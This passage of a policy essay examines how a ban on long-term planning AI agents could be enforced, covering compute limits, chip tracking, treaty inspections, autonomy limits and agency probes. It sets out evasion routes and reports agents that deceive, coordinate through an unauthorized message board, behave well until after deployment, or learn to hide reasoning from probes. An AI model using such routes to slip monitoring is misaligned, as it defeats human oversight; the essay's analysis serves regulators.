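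Researchers know much less about how inference compute affects performance than about how training compute does. They have fitted curves that relate training compute to performance across many similar models, but they have studied only a few methods of using inference compute, and the benefit varies with the method, the model and the difficulty of the task. A regulator would therefore have little basis for choosing a limit on inference compute.

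Many people can also run the same agent at once, perhaps without knowing about each other. Osogami worries that one of the copies will find a loophole that solves its task in a catastrophic way. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a loophole, and 10,000 people each run the agent once, the chance that at least one copy finds one is about 63%, even though every run stays within the limit.

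It is often unclear where a run begins and ends. An agent might spend a day mapping a company's network and save its notes, and another agent might use those notes a month later. The second agent would do little computation itself, but its plan would depend on the computation done by both.

A further difficulty is that an agent that keeps learning can retrain itself to carry out a plan without searching for it again. It then needs hardly any inference compute, because the results of the earlier search are built into the model.

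Some of these objections are easier to meet than others. More research could weaken the first. A law could partly meet the last by counting the search and the retraining as training compute, though somebody would have to keep counting after the agent had left its developer. The objection about many copies seems the hardest to answer. A company that runs a model on its own servers could add up everyone's use, but nobody could do so once people had downloaded the model and were running it themselves.

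Supporters of the 2024 proposal can reply more simply that regulators should leave inference compute unlimited and account for it when setting the limit on training. The proposal's limits depend on which resources might produce a dangerous agent, and that estimate can assume that someone will run the agent for a long time with the best available methods. If experts thought heavy use at inference could make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute, regulators would set the limit ten times lower. Regulators would not have to define a run or monitor users, but they would ban planners that would be harmless in ordinary use. Experts would also still need to estimate roughly how much capability inference compute can add.

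Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take without a human. He would still keep training compute as one part of regulation, and concedes that there is currently no better way than compute to evaluate a system for existential risk.

### Why regulators would still count compute

The main appeal of training compute is that a developer knows it before training begins. A regulator can test an agent's abilities only after it has been built, and by then it may be too late. The developer's plans include the number of parameters, the amount of data and the size of the computer, so a regulator could refuse permission before the agent is built. CFG likewise calls compute a "quantifiable, measurable lever" that affects only the most capable models.

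Osogami explains when a limit based on training compute works. Suppose people know from experience that agents trained with up to 10^24 operations carry very little risk. If a modest increase in training compute never makes an agent much more dangerous, then agents trained with up to 10^25 operations should be acceptable too, whatever else differs between them. He thinks this assumption is reasonable for ordinary language models, which have similar designs and differ mainly in size and data. It fails if an agent gets its ability from inference compute, or if a new method produces the same ability with far less training compute.

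His argument also needs a starting point. He suggests that an agent might count as very low-risk if it shows no bad behaviour for a certain time. Cohen would object if the agents were capable enough to hide something, but the suggestion is probably fine for agents as weak as those that 10^24 operations could produce in 2025.

In late 2026, the leading companies began discussing a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that a company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

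A limit on loss, unlike a limit on compute, would still work as training became more efficient, because a developer who trained an equally good predictor with a sixth of the compute would reach the same loss. But loss depends only on pretraining, the first stage of training, and Kaplan notes that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues use a separate scale, on which the two models are 0.74 points apart. At the pace they measured, the leading models take about 16 months to improve that much.

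Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Long-horizon reinforcement learners are Cohen's central example of a long-term planning agent, so the limit could push developers towards the systems he wants to ban. That is a serious defect in a rule about long-term planners. A limit on training compute is better in this respect, provided that regulators count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

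Developers could also cheat a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary English badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They would still include loss in a wider set of limits. For a ban on LTPAs, loss would be a useful second check, since a surprisingly low loss partway through training would be a sign to a regulator that a developer had found a much better method.

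### Would a falling limit work?

CFG saw that a fixed limit would go out of date, and wanted governments to lower theirs periodically as algorithms and hardware improved. Better algorithms are a good reason to lower a limit, but better hardware is not, at least when the limit is expressed in operations. A faster chip performs the same number of operations for less money, which only changes who can afford to reach the limit.

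In a note at the top of its recommendations, CFG proposes the opposite adjustment, that governments raise the threshold once people consider the models above it safe. The two adjustments are compatible, since the threshold would fall in response to better methods and rise in response to better evidence. But raising it is a poor fit for long-term planners, because Cohen thinks nobody can yet verify that they are as safe as they appear.

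Suppose a planner becomes dangerous at 10^28 operations with today's methods, and regulators leave a safety margin by setting the limit 100 times lower, at 10^26. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the limit stays fixed, the margin disappears in about two years and seven months. If regulators divide the limit by six every year, the margin stays the same. If they do this but efficiency improves ninefold a year, the margin still lasts about 11 years.

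So a falling limit can still work despite moderate errors if it starts with a generous margin, but it works poorly when the errors are large. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, where efficiency improves 50-fold a year, the margin would last only about two years and two months.

Lowering the limit too fast would also do harm. If efficiency improved only threefold a year while the limit fell sixfold, then after two years the limit would be 400 times lower than the level at which planners become dangerous, instead of 100 times lower. Regulators would ban more and more harmless planners for no gain in safety.

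Regulators could reduce both kinds of error by re-estimating how fast training efficiency improves each year instead of writing a schedule into law. Ho and colleagues' method offers a way to do this, but it assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for large and small training runs, which they did not have enough data to test. It also relies on models that have already been released. A company that discovers a much better training method has commercial reasons to keep it secret, so regulators would need confidential compute and capability figures from developers.

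A sudden discovery would be harder to handle. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If one breakthrough cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, it would use up the whole margin in the example at once. Regulators could lower the limit as soon as they heard of it, but anyone who had already used the method would have the agent.

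Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's output, is common and creates another gap, because the small model can be much better than its own training compute suggests. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. A regulator could also count the large model's compute, which would work when one company trained both. But a developer may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model, or whether such a model generated the text it gathered from the internet.

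A lower limit affects more developers, and much milder laws already face opposition for this reason. In October 2026, David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added at the end of November that the leading models were about 100 times above this threshold. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later suggests a smaller gap, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^25 or within a factor of ten of it.

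A limit that started at 10^26 and fell sixfold a year would reach the threshold Sacks objected to in about 15 months, and keep falling. The 2024 ban would cover fewer systems than the draft bill because it applies only to LTPAs, but developers of the systems it covered could not comply by filing paperwork.

A low limit would also apply to people using old methods. A university team that followed a 2024 recipe in 2028 would get a planner about as capable as a 2024 one, yet the team would face a limit based on the best methods of 2028. Regulators could approve specific old recipes, but they would then have to check that nobody had improved them.

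The most lasting difficulty is that more and more people could break the rule as the limit falls. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations. After four years of sixfold annual reductions, the limit would be 7.7 × 10^22 operations, which 100 of the same chips could reach in about three weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, so the chips would also be cheaper by then. Regulators who began by watching a few very large data centres would have to watch every organization with a hundred such chips.

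## How a prohibition would be enforced

A regulator can refuse permission only for a training run it knows about, so Cohen and colleagues proposed mandatory reporting and production controls alongside their ban on dangerously capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs). Governments would learn from the reports who was preparing to build such an agent, and production controls would limit who could get the resources to build one.

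Cohen has said little in public about how a ban would be enforced. He told the Center for AI Policy only that there was "other machinery" for making it more enforceable. Detailed plans for inspections, chip registers and research bans come from later writers, and Cohen and his 2024 co-authors may not agree with them.

A useful report on a proposed long-term planning agent would have to state how much computation its training will use, how far ahead the training rewards the agent for planning, and which existing model the developer is starting from. The regulator could then include the computation used to train that model in the total.

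Someone who means to break the law won't file a report, so the ban also depends on controlling the resources used to train these agents. Code and data are easy to copy, but chips are easier to control because a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialized ones.

### Other countries

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the US government could restrict other countries' access to the resources needed to build an LTPA, or sign treaties under which they adopt similar rules and everyone verifies compliance. He suggested export controls on hardware for countries with which diplomacy might be unreliable.

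Export controls don't restrict chips that a country already owns or can make itself. A treaty can cover those chips, but only if each government lets its rivals check how it uses them.

The most detailed plan for such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It combines Cohen's two approaches. Members would be allowed to own AI chips under supervision, and they would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, which would give other countries a reason to join.

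### A treaty about superintelligence

The MIRI draft covers a different class of systems from the 2024 proposal. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so much better than people at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In practice it limits training of every kind. It would ban a pure text predictor trained with 10^25 operations, which Cohen would exempt, but allow a planner trained from scratch with 10^21 operations, however long its horizon.

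The draft treaty also rests on broader arguments. Scher and colleagues argue that current training methods cannot reliably give any advanced AI the goals its developers want, and that a halt would also help with misuse, mass unemployment and concentrations of power. They don't rely on the claim that an agent would seize control of its reward. Someone could accept Cohen's argument about planners and still reject the treaty, but its methods matter to his proposal because enforcing a ban on planners would require finding and inspecting the same chips.

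The draft would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. The developer would hand over all of its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and estimate the run's total operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it began. They could later demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

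Under the draft, approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list. This may be the draft's most useful idea for a ban on long-term planning agents, because a regulator could leave long-horizon reinforcement learning off the list and permit other techniques.

### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues measure hardware in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The owner could still own the chips and use them remotely. Governments would register all such clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

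Large clusters are easy to find. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines that supply them are visible even on public satellite images. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Satellite images and electricity records would not reveal a cluster of 100 chips, so the authorities would rely on sales records, interviews, informants and sting operations.

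The draft includes a timetable for finding clusters of each size. The times are based on the assumption that the chips run at half their maximum speed, using a fast, low-precision number format.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10^24 operations | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
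| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls at about the time the cluster could reach the limit. This is a sensible way to set priorities, since a small cluster that goes undetected for three months can't do much new training in that time.

The timetable works less well for further training of an existing model. The draft sets a lower limit for this, 10^23 operations. A cluster of 100 chips could reach that limit in 12 days, 88 days before the authorities expect to find the cluster.

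New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably exists at only two or three plants. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore follow almost every new chip from production to installation. China's own chip industry is an exception, and the supply chain will become harder to watch as that industry grows.

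### Checking what the chips do

A data centre with 10,000 chips could break the main limit in little more than a day, so enforcers would have to monitor data centres as well as find them. Scher and colleagues want continuous checks inside by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check the declarations. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

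Inspectors could also make some kinds of cheating physically difficult. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. If the cables between its chips were slow, a company could keep serving its customers but would have difficulty training a successor.

Limiting the speed of the cables between chips works best for a model that learns from a fixed collection of text. An agent in reinforcement learning spends much of its computation attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Only the updates that follow require fast data exchange. Slow cables would still hinder training, but inspectors trying to detect a long-horizon planner would probably have to read the code as well.

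Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because improvements in training methods would gradually make a fixed limit on operations ineffective. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for training across scattered computers. An international body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, follow changes in their employment, and place auditors in some organizations.

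Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could monitor groups of that size. But Scher and colleagues admit that an effort to develop a new kind of AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers, which monitoring data centres would not detect. Cohen did not call for limits on research in the interview, and was counting on better science to end his ban.

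### From suspicion to punishment

Suppose American intelligence officers suspect there is an undeclared data centre in China. Under the draft, the United States would raise its concern, and China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the United States was not satisfied, it could request a challenge inspection. China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the inspection's approval, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

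The weak point in the draft treaty's inspection process is that the executive council must approve an inspection by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The suspected country would also have a say in who the inspectors were. Even a government that was complying might refuse an inspection to protect military secrets, and the other country couldn't tell from the refusal whether it was cheating. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own spies and satellites, and by requiring members to offer asylum to informants.

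If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues state the threat of attack openly because they think a threat deters better when everyone understands it. However, the attacking member would decide for itself whether its evidence was good enough. If it attacked an aluminium smelter by mistake, it could start a war between nuclear powers, which is a serious drawback in a rule meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

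Penalties short of force have a mixed record. International inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. The MIRI draft therefore requires a country that withdraws to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the clause depends on the threat of force.

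A national agency in each country would punish individuals and companies that violate the prohibition. The draft calls for penalties severe enough to deter violations but leaves the details to national law.

### A public model and a second developer

A company could train a text predictor with 5 × 10^25 operations. Cohen's exemption would apply because the predictor only imitates people. The company could then publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone could download a complete copy. A small group could use reinforcement learning to train its copy to pursue goals over months. The result may be a long-term planning agent, even though nobody who worked on the original broke the law.

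A limit that counts all training would add the original 5 × 10^25 operations to the group's own. If that total made the agent dangerously capable, the group would need permission that it could not get. A university or an established company would probably notice this and stop. It is harder to say what would happen to a group that kept quiet.

It wouldn't need much hardware. Scher and colleagues' figures imply the following times for a group with 16 H100s, the largest cluster it could keep outside a monitored facility.

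| Further training | Time on 16 H100s | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 operations | 18 hours | legal without a report |
| 10^22 operations | 7 days | anything above this needs approval |
| 10^23 operations | 73 days | anything above this is illegal |
| 10^24 operations | 2 years | illegal |

The group could therefore use up the whole allowance for further training in less than three months, on chips that no inspector was watching. It is uncertain whether this would be enough to produce a dangerous planner. Generating a token and learning from it takes roughly eight operations per parameter, or about 3.2 × 10^12 operations for a model with 405 billion parameters. At that rate, 10^23 operations cover about 31 billion tokens, or some 310,000 attempts at tasks that take 100,000 tokens each. That is plenty to teach a model one kind of work, but it may be too little to teach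 it to outwit people in general.

Memory is another obstacle. A model of that size takes up about 810 gigabytes before training begins, and sixteen H100s hold 1,280. Ordinary training needs several times as much memory as the model itself, so the group would have to adjust only a small part of the model, use a smaller one, or get more chips.

Controls would be much more likely to detect a group developing a prohibited agent if it rented chips from a cloud company. The chips would be in a declared facility, the company would know its customer, and inspectors could compare the declared work with power and network use. A group that bought 1,000 chips might appear in sales records. The most dangerous case is one in which a few weeks on a few chips are enough to develop the agent. In that case, the authorities would mostly depend on an informant.

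Some proposals would catch the agent later, if at all. An official could apply the legal maximum for agency proposed in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* only after obtaining the agent and measuring its agency. The draft's checks on chip use are mainly meant to detect training, so they wouldn't necessarily stop the group from running its finished agent. Scher and colleagues say that controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures, and they want a halt before any model is dangerous enough to need them.

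A group might be able to build a long-term planner without training a model. A program that picks the best of several plans generated by a publicly available predictive model may count as one, and limits on training would not apply to it.

A regulator can intervene easily only until the company publishes the model's weights, because until then there is one copy with one known owner. In the same interview, Cohen discussed SB 1047, a California bill on AI liability, and argued that developers should not openly release models that carry a substantial risk of critical harm. He compared this to releasing pathogens into the wild for people to study when they could be studied in a laboratory. But the bill wasn't about loss of control, and he did not connect the point to his exemption for imitators.

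A law that exempts an imitator from the ban should also require an assessment of what other people could turn it into. If the findings are alarming, the developer should have to keep the weights secure. This would be a real loss for researchers, who learn a great deal from open models.

No such rule can help with models that people have already published. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by the middle of 2025, many of them open. They accept that no one can stop people from using these models, but argue that governments can still prevent large modifications. Their best reply to the hard case is that if a treaty bars everyone from training or publishing a stronger predictor, the small group has to start from an old one, which may not be capable enough to matter. This reply gets weaker with every strong model that a company publishes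 before the treaty begins.

### Scattered chips and secret projects

A group could also avoid the 16-chip limit by dividing its chips among several locations. Ten houses with 16 H100s each could together perform 10^23 operations in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. Home internet connections are much too slow to reach that efficiency with ordinary training methods. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement better than most training, however, because the chips in each house can generate attempts independently and exchange results only occasionally.

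The draft counts chips as one cluster if people connect them to work together, even over a slow connection, so the ten houses would be breaking the rules. But each house would use only about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research on scattered training and let officials lower the limit to eight chips if necessary. They doubt that much lower limits would be practical, since the smallest clusters are the hardest to find.

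Governments have accepted this kind of gap before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect, but it still stopped its members from testing in the atmosphere. However, a ban on long-horizon planners could not tolerate a few violations, as a nuclear test ban can, if a single escaped planner could end human control.

A state could hide much more than a private group. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project with 1,000 of them would need 12 days to reach 10^24 operations, but more than three years to reach 10^26. With 10,000, it would reach 10^26 in about four months, but intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. How worrying this is depends on how much computation a dangerous planner requires, and better methods would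 help the secret project by reducing that amount.

Defenders can point out that such a project needs people as well as chips, and that any of the engineers, electricians and suppliers involved might disclose what they know. The draft would protect informants from retaliation and cancel any contract that required their silence. Hidden chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and a state that can't get new ones from the monitored factories would fall behind. These are good reasons to expect a long secret project to fail, but weaker reasons to expect the same of one that needs only four months.

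### What the inspectors would see

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems (2023)* made an early case for tracking computation to limit such systems, but warned that the tracking would create serious privacy risks. The MIRI draft could create such risks by allowing foreign officials to read a company's training code and look through data that might include medical or banking records. The state would also keep a register of powerful computers and a list of researchers to interview.

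Under the protections Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors could not remove storage devices or data, the system would log their access to data, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer visitors. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so the rules would not affect most hobbyists. Governments already place inspectors in private businesses. In the United States, two inspectors work permanently at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without inspectors on site.

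Unlike a meat inspector, someone inspecting an AI developer could learn a new training method and pass it to a government or a competitor. That would be trade secret theft and might also spread the knowledge the treaty is meant to contain.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that these enforcement measures would help authoritarian governments by arguing that having no treaty would be worse. Without one, they expect perhaps one to ten people to end up in control of a superintelligence. Their argument depends on that forecast, and a reader who thinks superintelligence is distant has little reason to accept the surveillance now.

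A ban on long-term planning agents could require more intrusive inspections than a limit on all AI training, even though it covers fewer systems. An inspector can enforce a limit on all training mostly by counting operations. To enforce the ban, the inspector has to find out what a run rewards and over what period, which means examining the code of every large run, including those that turn out to be legal.

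### Powers that American officials already have

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the US government would need a new law to track and license advanced AI, although several existing statutes could authorize part of that work.

Reporting requirements have the clearest precedent. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require companies to disclose how they trained and secured their largest models and how the models did in safety tests (Bloomberg Law, *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. According to one memo, the public arguments against the order's legality were weak, but earlier administrations had mostly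 used the power for one-off surveys, while Biden's order demanded continuing reports.

The same act lets the president allocate materials and facilities. In theory, the government could direct scarce chips to companies that met its safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work. That would come close to the production controls in the 2024 proposal. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks such an aggressive use is unlikely.

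Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more sceptical, arguing that the act exists to make industry produce things and does not clearly let the president force a company to hand over a model for vetting. They propose that companies voluntarily give government testers two or three weeks with a new model before release. This might help banks and local governments prepare for new hacking tools, but the testing would come too late to meet Cohen's proposal, which requires a decision before training.

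Export controls are stronger and faster. In August 2022, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia. After broader rules followed in October, Nvidia modified its chips to narrowly comply and sold the new versions to China, until the department restricted those too a year later. A regulator who sets a technical limit for long-horizon planning agents should expect developers to modify their agents to fall just within it.

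These controls do little about a small group that has downloaded a model. They generally do not cover published software, so a company can put weights online without a licence. The government could try to change the rule, but in the 1990s courts struck down similar restrictions on encryption software as violations of free speech. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that weights might receive less protection, because they instruct a computer and people cannot read them. No court had settled the question when the institute wrote.

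A court could also order the deletion of an unlawful planner after it had been built. Settlements with the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, have already required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. Deletion would work only if nobody had kept a copy and the planner had not copied itself.

The legal position was unsettled in late 2026. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that Trump said existing laws were enough to rein in AI, while experts warned that nobody had tested them on the most advanced models. The Defense Production Act, which a ban might rely on, was due to expire in December. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have already stretched the meaning of national defence to make the Act a general tool for intervening in the economy,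 and using it to ban long-horizon planners would stretch that meaning further.

By mid-October, the administration had created what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, but it had not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered or whether officials could use it to stop a long-horizon planner before it was trained.

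## Narrower restrictions on autonomous agents

Some researchers would let developers build capable AI agents but limit how long the agents act alone, or how strongly they pursue goals. Others want to build a system without goals. These ideas cover more of today's AI than the 2024 ban does, but it is less clear that they would stop an agent from seizing control of its reward.

### Counting actions

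Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human has to step in. The limit would apply however the developer trained the agent, so it would avoid the problems he sees in measuring computation.

Suppose a housing association uses an agent to arrange repairs. The agent can read tenants' messages, look at plumbers' calendars, book visits and send replies. Its developer would submit three things to a regulator:

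1. The action space, a list of everything the agent may do on its own. Here it has four entries.
2. The autonomy limit, which is the number of actions the agent may take before a human intervenes. The developer might propose 12 and would have to explain how it counts them.
3. Evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as test results and records of earlier runs.

The regulator would then decide whether the developer could deploy the agent. The count might include bookings and messages, which affect other people, but leave out the agent's internal reasoning.

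Osogami thinks developers can make each available action safe by leaving out the obviously dangerous ones, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger comes from combining these safe actions. The repair agent could use only bookings and messages to cancel a plumber's visit, ask the tenant to leave the door unlocked anyway, and send the address to a stranger.

Earlier research on safe agents often marked certain states of the world as off limits. Osogami considers this impractical for catastrophic risks, because nobody can list all the states that might lead to human extinction or observe enough of the world to notice them. An agent's actions are much easier to record.

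His rule lets an agent take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. If sequences of 11 actions have proved very safe, the repair agent may take 12, and if sequences of 12 then prove very safe, it may take 13.

The words "very low" provide a safety margin. If every sequence had a danger score, scores of zero or less were acceptable, and one more action could raise the score by at most 1, then a sequence that scored −1 would leave room for another action. A sequence that scored −0.2 would also be acceptable, but one more action might make it unacceptable. Nobody knows the real scores, and Osogami says his assumptions would need to be tested by experiment.

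### An agent that waits

A clean record doesn't show how close an agent has come to causing harm. Suppose the repair agent uses 11 actions to persuade different members of staff to send it passwords, and would misuse them in its twelfth. Unless somebody reads the messages and notices the pattern, its record will look clean after 11 actions, and the rule will permit the twelfth.

Osogami warns, when discussing safety tests, that an agent might behave well until some date after its deployment. Such an agent could build a clean record for sequences of any length, so his rule has the same weakness as the tests.

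People can't check every sequence either. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about 200 trillion sequences of 11 actions, so they have to test a sample. Even if an agent behaves the same in tests as in use, 30,000 harmless runs show only that the rate of harm is probably below 1 in 10,000. That may be good enough for a task like booking a plumber, but it is weak evidence that an agent won't cause human extinction.

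Developers could also evade the limit by making each action do more. An agent that may run programs could write one that sends a million messages, then run it as a single action. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude most coding agents, which can run any code they write.

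For everyone else, the rule would extend autonomy slowly. If each extra action took a month of evidence, an agent that started at 12 actions would need 82 years to reach 1,000. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but regulators could allow larger steps if they accepted more risk at each one.

An agent that reaches its limit may consult a human and continue under careful supervision. A repair agent that acted once a second would need approval 2,400 times in an eight-hour day. Staff could easily end up approving everything, the kind of rubber-stamping that Osborne warned MPs about in 2023.

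### Agents that act together

A developer could get around a limit of 12 actions by giving ten agents 12 each. Osogami would therefore draw all the actions of cooperating agents as one graph, with links that show which action led to which. By the same rule, a graph of *N* actions is acceptable once all graphs of *N* − 1 actions have proved very safe. If one program controls the agents, it can count their actions. Otherwise, the agents have to tell each other what they have done.

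He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The repair agent might put the code for a building's front door in a shared calendar, where another company's delivery agent finds and uses it. Each agent stays within its own limit, and neither developer knows that the two agents' actions have formed one longer sequence.

Deliberate cooperation is a more serious problem, because agents trying to exceed the limit have no reason to report their actions honestly. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that agents in the recent incidents had worked together towards goals that nobody had specified. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unauthorized message board, so a count that relied on their own reports would have missed much of what they did. A company could keep an independent log of all its agents' actions, but the log would not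 include the actions of other companies' agents.

### Measuring agency inside a model

Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want regulators to measure and limit agency. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, they treat agency as separate from intelligence, so a very intelligent system might have little agency. They object that most tests of AI agents measure how many tasks an agent completes, which conflates agency with intelligence.

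They divide agency into three parts:

- Preference rigidity is how firmly a system keeps the same preferences from one task to the next. A rigid repair agent might always choose the cheapest plumber, even for a dangerous leak.
- Independent operation is how far the system proceeds without human oversight. If a tenant forgets to give a flat number, an independent agent works it out from old messages instead of asking.
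- Goal persistence is how hard the system keeps trying when something blocks it. If the calendar is locked, a persistent agent looks for another way to book the visit.

Boddy and Joseph would measure these with probes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and a probe is a simple formula that estimates a property from those numbers. To make a probe for persistence, researchers could give a model many tasks with obstacles, record the numbers, and find the weighted sum that best separates the cases where it keeps trying from those where it gives up.

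A second probe would help control the property by identifying a direction in which to shift the model's internal numbers. The system would shift them until the first probe gives the desired reading. An operator would see a slider for each part of agency, running from −1 to 1. For an agent that helps run critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, so that it remains reliable. A research assistant might have more independence.

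Their short paper contains no experiments. The best evidence they cite is a 2024 study in which Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Other researchers have used related methods to make models more truthful and less inclined to flatter. These results make it plausible that probes for agency could work, but persistence may be harder to probe than a single fact such as a user's age. It is a pattern of behaviour that may last for days, and there may be no single direction inside the model that corresponds to it.

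If the probes did work, regulators could require high-risk agents to be tested with them under hostile conditions, much like bank stress tests, and could set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Regulators could also set an absolute ceiling, above which nobody could continue developing or deploying a system.

### When the reading is wrong

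Boddy and Joseph expect probes to be harder to fool than behavioural tests, because an agent can control what it writes more easily than its internal numbers. This is a good argument if developers have never trained the model against the probes. But a legal ceiling would give them a reason to do so, and the model might then learn to hide its persistence, much as OpenAI's model learned to hide its deceptive reasoning.

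The slider may also make its own measurement unreliable. Because the system shifts the internal numbers until the probe gives the right reading, a correct reading no longer proves much about behaviour. Regulators would need to check separately that an agent gives up sooner when its persistence is turned down.

A ceiling also requires a common unit. Boddy and Joseph would calibrate each slider by how much the readings normally vary on a standard set of tasks, and they expect each setting to then mean the same thing in every model. But the same setting could leave a strong model far more persistent than a weak one. They also give no formula for combining the three readings, so a legislature would have to decide whether an agent with high persistence and low independence exceeds the limit.

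The list omits the planning horizon. A chess program is persistent and needs no supervision, but its goals don't extend beyond the game. An agent that plans decades ahead might be no more persistent on any single task. To support a rule meant to catch long-term planners, the probes would also need to measure how far ahead an agent plans.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Cohen and Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the *Science* article, so they evidently don't see Scientist AI as competing with the ban.

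The paper argues that an AI system needs three things to be dangerous in the way it describes: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to state probabilities, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

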